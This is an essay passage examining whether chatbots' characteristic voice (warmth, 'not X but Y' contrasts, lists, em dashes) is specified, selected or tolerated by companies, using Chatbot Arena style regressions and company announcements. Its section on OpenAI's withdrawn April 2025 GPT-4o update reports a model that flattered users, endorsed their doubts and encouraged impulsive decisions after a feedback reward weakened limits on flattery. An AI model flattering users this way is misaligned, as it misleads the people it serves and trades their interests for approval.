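A developer could instead try to fix the reward model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that existing reward models reward slop and fail to recognise expert writing. Its method starts from pieces by human experts and learns a scoring guide for each writing task, choosing the criteria that best separate the experts' work from current models'. This could catch faults that nobody has listed. But the criteria depend on what current models get wrong, so a developer would have to learn them again once a new model picked up different habits.

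## Whether the voice is deliberate

Hardly anyone would call ChatGPT's goblins deliberate, or its warmth an accident. Most of the house voice is harder to place, partly because people use "deliberate" in different senses. Four verbs help to keep them apart:

- A company *specified* a trait if somebody there wrote down that the model should have it before the model did.
- It *selected* a trait if it released the version that users or raters preferred, and the trait helped that version win. Nobody needs to have described the trait, or even noticed it.
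- It *tolerated* a trait if its staff noticed it and left it in place.
- It *resisted* a trait if nobody there wanted it and they tried to get rid of it.

A specified trait is deliberate on anyone's definition, and a resisted one isn't. The disputes are about the traits in between.

Whether a trait is deliberate can also change over time. In January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4o became "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", and the company asked users what they thought. By late March, it reported slightly fewer emoji. OpenAI didn't say in the notes whether anyone had planned the increase, but after January it was at least tolerating it. The em dash had a similar history. In November 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT obey custom instructions to avoid em dashes, but Gizmodo pointed out that the company hadn't made them any rarer by default.

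### The argument from specification

The simplest case for deliberateness starts from what companies publish.

1. A company writes down the tone it wants.
2. It trains the model towards that tone and tests the result.
3. The finished model has the tone because of this training.
4. So the tone is deliberate.

The first two premises are easy to support for warmth. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said in writing that they want their models to be warm, and OpenAI tests its models' personality and style.

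The third premise is more doubtful, because the document may describe what the model already did. OpenAI calls its Model Spec descriptive "in many ways" and usually aims to keep it no more than three months ahead of its models' behaviour. OpenAI treats trained behaviour that conflicts with the Spec as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec. So an outsider who finds that the two agree can't tell which one OpenAI changed.

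A defender of the argument can reply that whether the style or its description came first matters less with each new model. Even if somebody at OpenAI first wrote "warm" to describe an existing model, the word then became a target for the next one. That seems right for recent models, since OpenAI had publicly decided to make ChatGPT warmer months before it released GPT-5.1.

But the argument only covers what the companies wrote down. Neither company has published a request for participial clauses or for contrasts that correct a view nobody held, so showing that those are deliberate too requires a different argument.

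### The argument from selection

1. Companies ask users or raters which version of a model they prefer.
2. They release the versions that do best.
3. Style affects which version does best.
4. Whoever picks a version for its results also chooses the style that helped to produce them, even without being able to describe it.
5. So the companies chose the voice.

OpenAI came close to confirming the first two premises in August 2024, when it announced an update to GPT-4o that, according to experiments and feedback, users "tend to prefer". It admitted that it couldn't tell users exactly how the new answers differed, because describing such changes in detail was still a research problem. The update is a clear example of a company selecting how a model responds without specifying it.

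The third premise has the most data behind it. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a public ranking. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out to measure how much of a model's score came from style. The ranking already used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into a strength for each model. They added a term for style:

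probability that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The style difference for length is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If γ were 1 and two models were equally strong, an answer twice as long as its rival would win 58% of the time.

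Li and colleagues included similar terms for headers, bold type and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose substantially.

In 2025 Arena added emoji and emotional tone, as judged by a Gemini model, to the style factors it corrects for in its rankings. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers may have beaten neutral ones because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them. With the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

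If raters shared this 64% preference, the formula for preference tuning with a β of 0.1 would make very positive answers about 300 times as likely relative to neutral ones (exp(0.575 ÷ 0.1)). That overstates the likely effect, because the models that write cheerfully may also write better answers. The length correction has the same problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A longer answer sometimes wins because it is more helpful, and correcting for length then scores the model too low.

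Other evidence supports this. The company Scale also runs a ranking based on users' choices, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes corrections for length, Markdown and loading time. Surge AI, which has a stake in the matter because it sells human ratings to AI developers, complains that Arena's voters don't check facts. In one of its examples, the winning answer included the claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as big.

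In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025) used Arena votes to estimate how much more people gained from chatbots in July 2025 than a year earlier. More intelligent models accounted for 61% of the average user's gain. For practical advice, tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain, depending on whether people choose a model for each request or stay with one company. Companies therefore have a good reason to work on style.

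The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. A company that releases the version of a model with the most helpful answers may also get frequent contrasts in its prose that the company never thought about. It would be odd to say the company chose them, just as it would be odd to say that a publisher who signs a novelist for her plots chose her semicolons.

Calling a style deliberate is more reasonable if the company keeps it after years of complaints. Evidence that length and formatting win votes has been public since August 2024. A company that kept choosing model versions by such votes knew roughly what style it was selecting, at least for those features. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for contrasts and participial clauses. Li and colleagues released their data and code, so another researcher could add a count of contrasts to the regression and see whether they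 win votes.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, even though OpenAI had told its models to avoid this tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company didn't catch the problem before release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

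Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It weighed these few testers' impressions against the good results and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the flattery was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

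The launch supports the selection argument, because users' approval decided it. But it also shows that such a choice may reveal little about what a company wants. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, and the expert testers, who knew the Spec best, had doubts. They and whoever approved the release would give different answers about whether OpenAI wanted the new tone.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, also attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Fortune quotes, had guessed something similar. She suggested that flattery probably wins a single comparison but that users hate it when it is everywhere. She compared the update to New Coke, which Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it did well in taste tests and which many customers then rejected.

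A second objection to the selection argument is that people who prefer one answer with a neat contrast in it haven't chosen to read a thousand of them. Their votes can produce a voice they dislike, in which case the company has selected a voice that serves neither its users' taste nor its own interests. The objection is weaker once a company knows about the problem. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to let concerns about personality block a launch even if user tests look good.

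### When users wanted the old tone back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author missed the old model's "warmth and understanding". Three days after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back.

OpenAI then changed GPT-5 as well, explaining that the model had "felt too formal before", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The change was subtle, and some users complained about that too. GPT-5.1 followed in November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes its most-used version as "warmer by default".

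The protesters were probably a small minority. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. The figure understates how many liked the tone, because people had to pick the old model deliberately and some may have been content with GPT-5.1. Still, OpenAI says that feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that a company can change the default for everyone in response to a fairly small group.

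They were also defending only part of the voice. The Reddit post praised warmth, while Platformer's Casey Newton, who had never felt attached to GPT-4o or o3, complained about their constant use of "it's not X — it's Y". If OpenAI restored the warmth by training on answers like GPT-4o's, the model could have picked up the contrasts from those answers too. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to check whether this happened.

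### The argument from convergence

The most interesting argument against deliberateness starts from the similarity between rivals.

1. A company that cultivates a voice for its brand wants to sound different from its competitors.
2. Models from competing companies mostly drift away from human prose in the same directions.
3. So the shared part of the voice isn't a cultivated brand voice.
4. So it isn't deliberate.

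The second premise is well supported, but the usual reply is that rivals train on much of the same web and sometimes on each other's answers, may hire similar people to rate answers, and compete on the same leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that companies can overfit to Chatbot Arena, learning to please its voters without improving as much elsewhere. It also found that some companies tested models there privately and published only selected scores. A company that enters several versions and releases the winner has let the voters choose its model's style, and a competitor that does the same will end up with a similar one.

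Shared web text could make models sound alike without anyone choosing the voice, which supports the conclusion that it is unintended. Shared leaderboards also make models sound alike, but because each company is trying to win, so a voice that resembles its competitors' can still be deliberate. Two airlines may similarly both train their crews to smile because they want the same passengers and care more about being liked than about standing out.

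So the argument's third step is reasonable, but its fourth doesn't follow. Convergence suggests that nobody specified the voice to set a brand apart, but it is hardly evidence against selection.

Differences between companies' models are also weak evidence that the voice is deliberate. Druck found that 65% of the words and phrases that models overuse are specific to one company's models. Claude Opus 5 favours "single most", for example, and Gemini 3.1 Pro favours "furthermore". Such habits aren't necessarily branding, since the goblins were also distinctive and OpenAI never wanted them.

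The phrases also change too fast for a brand voice. Of the phrases Druck found in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor, GPT-6 Astra, only 45% were common to both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. OpenAI does care about consistent tone, and in a 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol it tried to make quick and slow answers feel as if they came from the same model. It therefore seems unlikely that the company decided to replace so many of its model's pet phrases.

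### Critics who blame the companies

Caoui argues that companies largely set a model's style during training and compete on it. The votes show lasting differences. OpenAI's answers have become easier to read over time and Anthropic's more complex, while OpenAI's and Google's have become more assertive. But training can also produce a style that the company didn't choose. Caoui's evidence that companies choose their styles is mainly their own statements about warmth and character, and Anthropic is unlikely to have aimed for prose that is harder to read.

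In *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke analyzes a Reddit comment that he is sure ChatGPT wrote. He finds the same pattern throughout, a punchy sentence followed by an opposition and then a closing one-liner, as in "You're not the bigger person. You're just louder." Although he calls this a "house style" in his title, he is describing the house voice, since he doesn't suggest that OpenAI has written rules for it.

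Goedecke offers four theories of where the style came from:

| Goedecke's theory | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Raters like punched-up answers | Selected |
| People at AI companies can't tell good style from bad | Tolerated, if they noticed it at all |
| OpenAI was deliberately chasing scores on benchmarks like Chatbot Arena | Selected, and on purpose |
| It is an awkward result of the training data | Unintended |

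Of the four theories, only the one about benchmarks implies that OpenAI was pursuing a goal, and Goedecke doesn't choose between them. He complains that he can't understand why OpenAI has been so slow to drop the style. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, he writes that nobody really knows.

His best evidence is a comparison between OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 "didn't talk like this at all", he writes, while GPT-4o had, if anything, got worse. If he is right, OpenAI could build a capable model without the style but still kept it in the one that most people used, which would suggest that the company tolerated it. But the comparison is one reader's impression, and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, so its size may explain the difference.

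Goedecke also praised Claude for not writing this way, but that praise no longer holds. Claude Opus 5 scores about 2.5 times the human level on Druck's measure of mannered prose, while GPT-6 Astra scores 1.2 times. Opus 5 uses comparisons of the form "less like a … and more like" at roughly 105 times the human rate.

### Three tests

Different parts of the voice may have different histories, so general arguments about it are of limited use. It helps to ask of each trait whether the company specified it before it appeared, whether the company removed it after noticing it, and whether the company would restore it if it vanished. The last question separates what the company wants from how the trait began, because a trait that began by accident has become part of the product if the company would restore it.

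| Trait | Specified before it appeared? | Removed once noticed? | Restored if it vanished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Yes for GPT-5.1; evidence missing for earlier models | No, only the flattery | Yes, OpenAI did so in 2025 |
| Bulleted lists | Evidence missing | Reduced, more than once | Probably, in moderation |
| Creature metaphors | No, only playfulness | Yes, after some months | No, except for users who ask |
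| "Not X but Y" | No published request | Not by September 2026 | Evidence missing |

Warmth comes closest to passing all three tests. OpenAI's published request for a warm default dates from February 2025, but people had been using GPT-4o since May 2024, so the request doesn't show that the warmth was deliberate from the start. Earlier instructions to raters may have asked for the same thing, but OpenAI hasn't published them. OpenAI much more clearly acted on purpose after users found GPT-5 cold. It restored warmth within weeks and then added more. But it limited how much warmth it would restore, and it retired GPT-4o's exact personality despite renewed protests.

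Lists were common enough by August 2024 for Li and colleagues to correct for them, before OpenAI published its formatting guidance in February 2025. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have adjusted how much their models use lists without trying to eliminate them. OpenAI reported fewer levels of headings and bullets in March 2025 and fewer bullet-heavy answers in May 2026, while Anthropic loosened its limits in September 2026. A company whose model stopped using lists would have a good reason to bring some back, since Caoui found that users value formatting most when they want information or practical advice.

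The goblins fail the first and third tests, but OpenAI tolerated them for about four months. It counted them in November 2025, thought the increase harmless, and removed the cause only in March 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single little goblin could be "harmless, even charming".

Newton was publicly complaining about the contrasts by August 2025, and a year later Druck still found them in GPT-6 Astra at twelve times the human rate. OpenAI may have tolerated them, or it may have tried to remove them and failed. The drop in em dashes suggests that companies can remove a well-known habit once they work out how. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) compares the model with Opus 5, which already used them about as often as people do, so the new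 model must use almost none. It still uses 2,548 other words, phrases and patterns at least twice as often as people do.

To demonstrate GPT-5.1's warmer tone, OpenAI's announcement of the model included an answer to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting and feared that everyone thought they were an idiot. The answer has three contrasts, ending with "That's the opposite of foolish — that's resilience." One of them, "You're not an idiot", at least corrects something the user had suggested. Whoever picked this example either liked the contrasts or didn't mind them.

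OpenAI may not have wanted to keep the contrasts. Another sample in the same announcement, about baseball statistics, ends with an offer that begins "If you want". Four months later, OpenAI listed that phrase among the teasers it was cutting from GPT-5.3 Instant. Its staff may not have seen the phrase as a fault in November, and the same could be true of the contrasts. There is also little evidence about whether OpenAI would restore the contrasts if a model lost them. Apart from Goedecke's impression of GPT-4.5, nobody has documented an OpenAI model losing them, and the users who mourned GPT-4o asked for other things.
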